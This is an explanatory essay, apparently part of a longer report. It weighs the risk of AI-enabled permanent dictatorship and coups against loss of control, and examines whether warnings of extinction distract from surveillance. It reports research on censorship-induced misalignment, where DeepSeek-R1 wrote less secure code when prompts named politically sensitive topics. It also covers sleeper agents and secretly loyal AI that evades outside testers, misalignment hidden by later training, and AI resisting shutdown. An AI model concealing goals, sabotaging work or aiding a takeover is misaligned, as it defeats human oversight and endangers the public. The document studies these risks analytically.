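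A government that orders companies to make their models deny political facts might unintentionally make those models dishonest about other subjects too. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), mixing 1–5% of flawed examples into otherwise clean data was enough to cause substantial dishonesty, including in areas unrelated to those examples. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), models fine-tuned on severely incorrect medical answers had an overall deception rate of 34.46, compared with 22.16 for models fine-tuned on ordinary medical data.

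*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes a possible example. The company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer. It used 121 descriptions and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model then scored the code for security flaws. With no special description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

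Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, DeepSeek-R1 built a Uyghur-themed web application with an administration panel open to anyone. The website it built for a football fan club had milder flaws. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan. CrowdStrike ran the published model without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the refusals came from the model itself.

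CrowdStrike does not know why the code got worse. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to sabotage anyone. It suggests emergent misalignment as one possible explanation, in which training on the Party's values may have led the model to associate certain words with bad behaviour in general. But the model may also have picked up those associations from ordinary text. The scoring is another weak point. A person checked only 85 of the scores and found that the scoring model was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time, but that sample is too small to show whether the scoring model made more mistakes on the sensitive prompts.

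Even if censorship does cause this kind of damage, a censored model may still contain the truth. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested this on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen protests, and chose 90 for the final test from those that one of the models answered least accurately. They then counted how many of more than 1,500 verified facts appeared in the answers. The smaller model gave 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question, and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics. The new training could not have supplied those facts, so the model must already have contained them. They did not examine whether the censorship affected the models' behaviour on other subjects.

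*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when training contradicts what the paper calls a model's "beliefs". It measures these beliefs in two ways. One is the probability that the model gives to the true answer in a multiple-choice question. The other is a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true.

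They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, another Alibaba model, on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In the trivia set, a mildly wrong answer placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one placed it afloat in the Gulf of Mexico. They then asked the model unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment. After training on mildly wrong mathematics answers, 4% of its responses were misaligned. After training on the most extremely wrong ones, more than 60% were, although its general abilities had hardly declined. The model now gave wrong answers to open questions but still preferred the true ones in multiple-choice tests.

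In a further experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on false answers about 12 facts from recent news. They produced one set of answers by instructing the model to assert the false outcome, and another by describing a world in which it had really happened. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained by the first method, misalignment was highest where the true fact was best preserved inside the model (correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of test questions). Two automatic checks for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of the false training data, so a developer relying on them would have had almost no warning.

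Together with the study of Qwen3, this suggests how censorship might do harm. A model that recites official history but still contains the suppressed facts resembles the more damaging case. If the harm arises this way, a state that kept the facts out of the training data might get a model with fewer side effects, though its users would be worse informed.

But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test censorship, and they warn that training a model to deflect questions or withhold information differs from training it to contradict information it contains. They also used only one fine-tuning method, on models from two families, Qwen and Gemma. Their results even give a reason to doubt that censorship causes broad misalignment. Qwen3.6, one of the models they trained, may already have been censored, since Casademunt and colleagues found heavy censorship in a close relative, Qwen3.5. If it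 was, the censorship had not made it broadly misaligned, because it still gave only 4% misaligned answers after the mildest false training in mathematics.

Later training may have hidden the damage. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), cited by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, found that after further training on harmless data, a model can pass general tests for misalignment but still be misaligned on prompts that resemble the original bad data. CrowdStrike's results would fit that pattern, because DeepSeek-R1 generally wrote good code but did worse when a prompt mentioned a forbidden subject.

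Other studies suggest that the effects are mostly limited to the censored subjects. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models. R1's answers differed clearly from theirs on 100 questions sensitive in China but not on 100 questions sensitive in the United States. A version of R1 hosted by Amazon showed no such difference even on the questions sensitive in China, so results from one version of a model may not hold for another.

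*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) finds a distinct internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, independent groups have removed the parameters most associated with censorship from R1 and report that it still does about as well on standard tests. This suggests that censorship is fairly separable from the model's other abilities, though not completely, since R1 may stop reasoning step by step when a prompt mixes a sensitive question with ordinary ones.

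A direct test would take three copies of one uncensored model and train one to deny political facts, another to refuse political questions, and a third to refuse an equal number of harmless questions. Researchers would then compare the copies on unrelated tasks. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

Even a clear result would not amount to loss of control. Insecure code and hostile answers can harm users, but people can still withdraw the model. For the mechanism to matter with AGI, the fault would have to persist in much more capable systems and go undetected in their developers' tests. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues expect standard tests to catch broad misalignment after training. They think misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the kind CrowdStrike may have seen, would be much harder to find.

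### Would a freer world be safer from AGI?

The opposing view is that loss of control depends mainly on technical alignment. Kasirzadeh explains that the usual argument for the decisive hypothesis has two premises. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an AI system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

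The argument that AGI could escape human control does not depend on the political system. A machine that resists shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal has the same reason to resist a parliament as a dictator. If nobody knows how to give AGI safe goals, free and unfree societies are both in danger, and dismantling surveillance platforms would not make those goals safe. Causation may also run the other way, with unsafe AI reducing political freedom. Bengio treats AI systems that pursue harmful goals as a threat to democracy, so someone who cares most about political freedom might sensibly work on alignment first.

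The technical argument explains why a misaligned AGI would be dangerous. It leaves open whether anyone would build one, how long they would test it, and who could stop them. Suppose *p* is the chance that developers will build a misaligned AGI unless someone intervenes, and *q* is the chance that someone intervenes in time:

Risk of loss of control = *p* × (1 − *q*)

If *p* is 50% and *q* is 40%, the risk is 30%. If repression silences enough critics to reduce *q* to 20%, the risk rises to 40%. If better alignment research had already reduced *p* to 2%, the same fall in *q* would raise the risk only from 1.2% to 1.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show that both sides can be partly right. Progress on alignment may matter far more than politics, but repression would still be a risk factor as long as alignment remained unsolved.

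The formula also suggests that it matters where repression happens. Moscow's police can use metro payments to find protesters without affecting *p* or *q* much, unless the practice worsens rivalry between states. Pressure on engineers, journalists and regulators in the few countries that could build AGI would affect *q* directly.

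## Could advanced AI make authoritarian rule permanent, and how does that compare with loss of control?

Repression may make loss of control more likely, but at its worst it could itself be an existential catastrophe. Lock-in is a state so stable that later generations cannot change it. Stable totalitarianism is the lock-in of a regime that tries to control nearly every part of its subjects' lives. No regime has yet achieved stable totalitarianism. People who think advanced AI could make it possible mostly argue that AI would remove the things that have brought dictatorships down.

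### How dictatorships have ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considered whether a stable totalitarian world order might emerge. Describing a draft of the chapter on the economics website Econlib (2005), he wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy. In both countries, a leader's death gave power to people who wanted something different, but it did not end one-party rule, and the Chinese Communist Party still governs today.

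Other dictatorships have fallen to their own officers, as Portugal's did in 1974, or to foreign armies, as Nazi Germany did in 1945. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power and restore strict Soviet rule, but troops refused to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. In Romania in 1989, crowds drove out Nicolae Ceaușescu once the army had changed sides.

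An unarmed crowd can rarely defeat soldiers who are willing to shoot, so a revolt usually needs help from inside the regime. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. A ruler who could replace all of them with machines would have much less to fear from mutinies, strikes and palace plots, and therefore from popular revolts.

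### Four tools for staying in power

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes four tools that could give a ruler this independence. He assumes "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. This is a demanding version of AGI because it exceeds the best people, not just typical ones.

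Fully autonomous weapons would reduce a ruler's dependence on soldiers. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. In remarks reported by Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million-drone army* (2026), he said that human soldiers can question or refuse an unlawful order. A drone army could remove that check. His main fear is that such weapons would require too few people with "fingers on the button".

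Mass surveillance would make it harder for plotters and protesters to organise. Amodei thinks powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, read the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Present systems are far less capable and struggle to find a few real opponents without also flagging many innocent people.

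Personalised propaganda would weaken people's wish to resist. An AI agent that had interacted with someone for years could use what it had learned to shape their opinions, and Amodei thinks much more powerful models could in effect brainwash many people, perhaps most. His evidence is thin. He extrapolates from "AI psychosis" and people's attachment to AI "girlfriends", which suggest that chatbots can strongly affect some users, but a state would need far more influence than that to control what a whole population believes.

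An AI that gives strategic advice would help a ruler use the other tools well. Amodei calls such an adviser a "virtual Bismarck", after the nineteenth-century Prussian statesman, and expects it to improve diplomacy, military planning and research too.

None of the four tools prevents a ruler from dying, so succession needs a separate argument. Human officials can adopt a new leader's aims, as China's did under Deng, but AI systems could go on enforcing the old ruler's instructions after his death, because software does not age and engineers can copy it exactly. A ruler would have to want this arrangement and set it up before he died, and his heirs would have to be unable to undo it.

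AI might also protect an authoritarian state from defeat by other countries. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter an AI-equipped aggressor, because powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He thinks other defences, such as drones and cybersecurity, would work only for a country with AI of similar power. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, the leading country's advantage might grow until nobody could catch up. Even with a balance of power, several blocs could each repress their own people indefinitely, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

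Amodei says he is not claiming that the danger is certain or even likely, and his replies to objections mostly show that nobody can rule it out. He wants democracies to lead in AI partly because of this danger. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since his company supplies their defence and intelligence agencies. But he also puts AI companies fourth on his list of actors to worry about, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and other non-democratic countries with large datacentres.

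### How a few people could take power

An existing dictatorship might use these tools to stay in power, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are more concerned with how a small group, or even one person, could create a new one, including in an established democracy. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

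They warn that a leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. A head of state might insist that military AI put his commands above the law, and the armed forces might accept such systems before adequate safeguards exist because of competition with other countries. The leader might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have historically been enough for a coup if they could stop other forces from intervening.

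An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve the public. If AI systems design their own successors, the head of a company could have each generation pass this loyalty to the next without any employee knowing. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, to demonstrate that such concealment is possible. If one project moved far ahead of the others, a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to millions of superhuman systems, which could help them plan a coup and hide the preparations.

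The report's summary ends with a story that combines the three dangers. In 2030 the US government merges the most advanced AI work into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, wide authority. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to make every future system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers fail to detect this, and the armed forces adopt the systems. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The story depends on one project being far ahead, nobody effectively supervising its director, and every test missing the hidden loyalty.

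*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post from 2026, argues that less advanced systems could already help a group seize power. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that lets people attack digital infrastructure faster and with less expertise. The post expects rival companies' models, and eventually freely available ones, to match those abilities, which would let a smaller group cause serious disruption timed to help a coup. But disruption alone would not keep the group in power. After shutting down a capital's electricity, it would still need people or machines to govern the country.

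### How long is "permanent"?

Whether a regime lasts depends on its remaining chance of falling. As a simplified model, suppose that this chance, *r*, is the same every year. The regime's chance of surviving for *n* years is then:

Chance of survival = (1 − *r*)^*n*

With a 2% yearly chance of falling, it survives a century with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.1%, survival for a century would become likely, at about 90%. Longer periods show an even greater difference:

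| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

These rates are invented, and nobody knows what the real ones would be. Even the most stable regime in the table would probably not last a million years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk of falling would have to be no more than about 1 in 1.4 million. So a tool that makes revolt much harder could greatly prolong a dictatorship without making it permanent.

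The constant rate is also an assumption, and there are historical reasons to doubt it. The risk may be higher at particular moments, especially when a leader dies. Suppose the regime with a 0.1% yearly risk also goes through three successions in a century, each with an extra 20% chance of bringing it down. Its chance of lasting the century would fall from 90% to about 46%, and most of the risk would come from succession.

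However, people who are unsure how stable an AI-equipped dictatorship would be should take very long survival more seriously than their average guess at its annual rate of collapse suggests. If someone thinks that rates of 2% and 0.1% are equally likely to be correct, they should average the two chances of surviving a century, 13% and 90%, which gives about 52%. Averaging the rates instead gives 1.05% a year, and only a 35% chance of lasting a century. Over a thousand years, the correct answer is about 18%, while the averaged rate gives only about 1 in 38,000.

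### What the published estimates measure

The best-known estimates of the two dangers cover different events and periods. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century at 1 in 10. Caplan, quoting his own estimate on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He acknowledged that his estimate involved guesswork.

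80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, ranks global problems by how much they need more people working on them. A copy of its list in Small Wars Journal (2026) puts power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, compared the same two AI dangers when he introduced the report on an online forum.

| Judgement | Date | What it covers | Result |
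|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century | 1 in 10 |
| Caplan | 2008 | World totalitarian government that begins within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | 5% |
| Davidson | 2025 | AI-enabled coups compared with takeover by AI | "Comparable in importance", but much more neglected |
| 80,000 Hours | January 2026 | Problems that most need more people | Power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second |

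Caplan's figure is hard to convert to the same period as Ord's. If the risk were spread evenly over a thousand years, 5% would come to about 0.5% a century, a twentieth of Ord's 10%. But Caplan did not say the risk was even, and the arrival of AGI might concentrate much of it in a few decades. He also made his estimate long before today's AI systems existed. And his estimate counts only a regime that lasts a thousand years, whereas an AI would have to succeed only once to kill everyone.

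The categories may also overlap. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes an unrecoverable dystopia, and EA Crux Project's *Lock-in*, an unsigned online reference work, describes his 1 in 10 estimate as including lock-in. If that is right, adding a separate estimate for lock-in would count some futures twice. But Ord's estimate is for unaligned AI, so it presumably excludes a tyranny whose AI does exactly what the ruler wants.

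80,000 Hours ranks "extreme power concentration" second in its list of problems, but this ranking is an even weaker guide to probability, because a less likely problem can rank higher if fewer people work on it. The category is also much broader than permanent dictatorship. The ranking is therefore consistent with *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, in which 80,000 Hours says it does not consider such outcomes "particularly likely", since a regime would have to overcome serious technical obstacles and resistance at home and abroad.

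80,000 Hours has also changed its ranking as its view of AI has widened. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* says that AI had been at the top since 2016, but that the old entry was mainly about AI with goals opposed to human interests, and more issues had since "come into view". *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* now names both loss of control and the use of AI by dictators and others to concentrate power as examples of the highest-ranked AI risks.

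Amodei's essay treats AI that acts against human wishes and the use of AI to seize power as separate categories of risk. It devotes a long section to each but gives no probability for either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Amodei is not blunt enough about the risk of AI acting against human wishes. He thinks using the mild word "autonomy" instead of "AI takeover" or "everyone dies" makes the threat easy for readers to ignore.

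### Which outcome would be worse?

Davidson has argued that a single person taking over the world might be even worse than a takeover by AI. He adds that work on preventing coups would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad, because so few people work on the problem. Some readers of his post replied that this second claim fails if a coup makes AI takeover less likely.

A numerical example illustrates their objection. Suppose no takeover is a loss of 0, human takeover a loss of 10, and AI takeover a loss of 100. Suppose also that a successful coup would end the race to build more powerful AI, and that there would otherwise be a 20% chance of AI takeover. The expected loss without the coup is then 0.20 × 100 = 20, twice the loss from the coup, so on these assumptions preventing the coup makes the expected outcome worse.

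One reply in the discussion was that successful coups would tend to happen in worlds where AI takeover was already unlikely. The leader of an AI-enabled coup has to trust AI systems with enough power to seize a country. If the systems then hand that power to the leader, alignment was probably going fairly well. If the chance of AI takeover in such worlds is only 5%, the expected loss without the coup is 5, and preventing the coup is better after all.

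Several participants added that a coup in one country might leave the international race running, and that a misaligned AI might obey a human ruler for a while because he was useful, then take power openly later. The reply therefore depends on how much a successful coup reveals about the AI's goals, and nobody has evidence on that.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, which is a moral judgement about what life under such a ruler would be like. On Greaves's expected-value test, a global dictatorship that almost certainly lasted would be nearly as bad as extinction. If human takeover is as bad as AI takeover, avoiding AI takeover through a coup no longer looks fortunate. A short dictatorship would be less bad because humanity could recover from it.

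The clearest difference between the two dangers is the chance of recovery. Nobody can reverse extinction, but people living under a dictatorship might eventually overthrow or outlast it. This difference disappears if a misaligned AI takes control without killing everyone. The survivors would be powerless, and they might find it hard to tell whether a hidden ruler controlled the AI or nobody did.

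### Timing and the value of extra effort

The extreme versions of both dangers require very capable AI, so they may arrive at about the same time. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be one or two years away, although it could take much longer. A post from the research organisation Forethought, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, gives more than a 1 in 3 chance that an intelligence explosion will begin within ten years. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI so quickly that its abilities rise far faster than before. The post expects that several new ways of making institutions last would follow soon afterwards.

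Authoritarian rule could become more durable before then, through tools governments already use. Amodei suggests that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without any clear moment when outsiders would know they had to respond. In a later 2026 essay, he writes that Claude Mythos Preview proves that AI models are already tools of "global and national strategic consequence". That makes both dangers look closer, but it does not show which would come first.

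How much one more person could achieve is a separate question. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with tens on each of many other risks. A newcomer to a neglected field may find important work that nobody has done, but a field can also be small because nobody knows what would help. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about the organisation's article on power concentration, suggests that seizures of power are the most important route to concentrated power but says it is unclear when to intervene. An attempt may look like an ordinary erosion of checks and balances early on, and by the time it is obvious it may be too late to stop.

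Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that many precautions guard against both coups and loss of control. Auditors who look for hidden goals in a model could find a secret loyalty to its owner or a goal of its own. Monitoring AI systems for suspicious behaviour, publishing what they can do and preventing insiders from tampering with training would also help against both. Davidson adds that if governments refuse to slow AI development because they see little evidence of misalignment, the risk of a coup might still persuade them.

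The report acknowledges that the leader these precautions are meant to restrain may be able to remove them. It replies that some safeguards need more than one party's consent to remove, and that leaders may never consider seizing power if no clear opportunity arises. One commenter suggested, more cynically, that officials who fear a coup might put their own allies in charge of AI laboratories. Letting a government appoint a laboratory's overseers could then make a coup easier, while giving several independent bodies access to the audits would make it harder.

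### Objections to the comparison

Lasting human rule through AI requires systems that are powerful enough to replace an army and still reliably obey the ruler. If alignment fails, the ruler loses control along with everyone else, so an attempted coup could become an AI takeover. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's post observed that conspirators may be especially vulnerable to this, because most people would oppose their plan and they could not easily use human staff to supervise the machines.

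This makes the probabilities of the two dangers depend on each other. If aligning powerful AI is nearly impossible, stable human dictatorship through AI is unlikely, but loss of control is a serious threat. If alignment is easy, the opposite is true. It would be a mistake to add an estimate of the risk of dictatorship that assumes AI will be obedient to an estimate of the risk of losing control that assumes it won't, because both assumptions can't be true at once.

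Another objection is that permanent authoritarian rule is conjecture. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a researcher on lock-in, finds the coup scenario convincing but says that it has had "little empirical work". The documented effects of present tools are also much weaker than those in the scenarios. In Beraja and colleagues' study, police AI reduced unrest in China but did not stop it. That helps the government, but to last a thousand years, a regime would have to suppress nearly all serious opposition, including from within its own leadership.

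A commenter on the Forethought post doubts that lock-in would last even with much better technology, arguing that actors who fix their aims forever will lose to actors who can still change, as in a faster form of evolution. This is a good reason to doubt that a single locked-in state would last among many competitors, but a weaker one for a world government, which would have no outside competitor, or for a few blocs that agreed to leave each other alone. Even then, a regime that could not adapt might fail to deal with a disaster its founder had not foreseen.

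There is also a moral objection to comparing the dangers by expected value. Suppose a government now holds 10 million people in labour camps, and a research programme would reduce the chance of permanent dictatorship by one in a million. If 10 trillion people might live under that dictatorship, the programme prevents 10 million cases of oppression on average, so by expected value it is worth as much as freeing everyone in the camps. With 100 trillion future people, it is worth ten times as much. The result depends on the one-in-a-million figure and the number of future people, and nobody has reliable evidence for either.

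This method gives a prisoner today the same weight as a future one, but critics object that in practice speculative future populations are so large that they outweigh any number of people whose suffering is certain. A defender can answer, like Baum's futurists, that all lives count equally. Someone might accept that answer and still refuse to base decisions about the camps on such uncertain numbers.

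*Democratising Risk*, a chapter on the study of existential risk, calls for scholars to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly, use a wider range of methods, and make the field's judgements more democratic. For the comparison between dictatorship and loss of control, this would mean letting people who have lived under repression help judge how bad a lasting dictatorship would be. The one-tenth figure in the debate about coups was not based on such input.

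## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from surveillance?

The distraction hypothesis is the practical counterpart of the objection to letting speculative future people outweigh today's prisoners. Applied to surveillance, the hypothesis is that warnings of extinction reduce the attention and money that go to people living under surveillance now. Counting articles about extinction cannot establish this, because those articles may have replaced stories on unrelated subjects or added to the total coverage of AI.

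### Four versions of the claim

People who call talk of extinction a distraction may mean that the public can only worry about so much, that news outlets have limited space, that funders have limited money, or that technology companies benefit when people argue about distant dangers. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that "humans and their institutions have finite attention", and that public discussion tends to settle on one topic because people take cues from each other about what to focus on. Mass surveillance comes first in their list of risks they consider more pressing, and they also name misuse of AI by authoritarian governments. They don't want research on existential risk to stop. They compare it to asteroid defence, which gets some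 funding but isn't a global priority because a strike is so unlikely.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay from December 2025, O'Sullivan writes that present harms "dissolve into background noise" when people debate whether AGI might eliminate humanity. One of his examples is the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements are dictated by algorithmic surveillance. He partly blames journalists who present every improvement in language models as a step towards AGI, often relying on the companies that build the models.

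Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) concentrate on funding in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They argue that work on present harms and work on distant risks could in theory inform each other, but that "this complementarity breaks down" under longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. O'Sullivan adds that money and prestige draw young researchers to questions about superintelligence.

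Meredith Whittaker is the best-known critic to connect surveillance with the hypothesis that talk of extinction is a distraction. She leads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and she left Google after organising its employees against a military drone contract. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google to warn that AI might destroy humanity. Whittaker responded in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that such talk is "distracting us from what's real on the ground", above all from the few corporations that control the technology. A month later, according to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized, it's worse than that* (2023), she gave a speech in Berlin on AI, privacy and "the surveillance business model".

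Whittaker is mainly concerned with surveillance by companies, but she doesn't separate it from surveillance by states. In an interview quoted in Thought Shrapnel's *AI = surveillance*, she describes AI products as "surveillance systems that are being marketed to those who have power over us" and names employers, governments and border control as the buyers.

### What alarming headlines do to people's worries

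The best evidence on the public's worries comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists, both at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom could take part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

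Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read five about AI's immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times* so that the tone would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance that it would happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses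 tested. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
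| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. Six of the lower seven effects are positive, whereas we would expect negative effects if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms. In June, participants in every group still thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them than existential ones. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

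The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly misses statistical significance. It didn't recur in June's larger sample, so it may have been chance. But only the May experiment had British participants, and each person in it rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while people in the June experiment rated all of them. Some distraction among British readers therefore remains possible.

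The June experiment's result wasn't significant, but the experiment could also have missed a small effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the three 10-point ratings of immediate harms. A large distraction effect from these headlines is therefore unlikely, at least among Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi report no separate result for surveillance. The immediate harms they discuss are mainly bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses. Their finding may well apply to surveillance too, but people often don't notice when someone is watching them. With few daily reminders, worry about surveillance might be easier to displace than the fear of losing a job.

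The experiments also measured the effect of a single reading. By early 2024, participants had been exposed to a year of public warnings about extinction, so even the control group had probably heard them. If those warnings had already reduced concern about present harms, five more headlines might have made little difference. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give every risk the highest score, whereas a newspaper editor has limited space on the front page and must choose which risks to put there.

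Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

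### Is worry a fixed quantity?

Psychologists have studied a more general version of this question for years, mostly in connection with climate change. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have limited emotional resources, so fear of one threat leaves less for others. The rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, holds that worry about one threat spreads to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes both and calls the earlier evidence mixed.

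The COVID-19 pandemic offered a natural test of whether a new threat displaces concern about an existing one, because it frightened people everywhere at once. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

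Other studies, however, suggest that one threat can draw attention away from another. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites evidence that worry about climate change, online discussion of it and attention to media coverage of it all fell during the pandemic. It also cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

These results may be compatible, because people's attention can shift without their worries changing. A person can be as afraid of climate change as before and still spend the evening reading about a virus. If the same is true of AI, Hoes and Gilardi could be right that extinction headlines don't reduce people's concern about present harms, and critics could also be right that those harms get less coverage.

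The comparison with COVID-19 probably overstates how likely talk of extinction is to distract people from surveillance. The pandemic closed schools and threatened people's health and income, so they had to think about it every day, but they don't have to think about extinction from AI that often. Surveillance and loss of control also involve the same technology, so someone who has just learned to distrust AI for one reason may find it easier to distrust it for another. The rise in concern about immediate harms in February 2024 fits that explanation.

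### Which warnings move people to act?

People can stay worried about a risk without signing a petition or writing to a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to take such steps. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which researches public attitudes to AI risk. They take the danger of extinction seriously and want more public pressure for rules on AI, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings of extinction to fail.

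In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time. This method forces people to choose between worries, which rating each message separately does not.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six. Wording also mattered, since one badly received message about AI as a therapist made the whole mental health theme do worse.

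If warnings of extinction rarely move people to act, they are unlikely to be diverting much public effort from other political causes. Surveillance wasn't one of the six themes tested, so the results don't show how warnings about it would have compared. The researchers also didn't check whether reading about extinction made people less willing to act on concerns about jobs or children.

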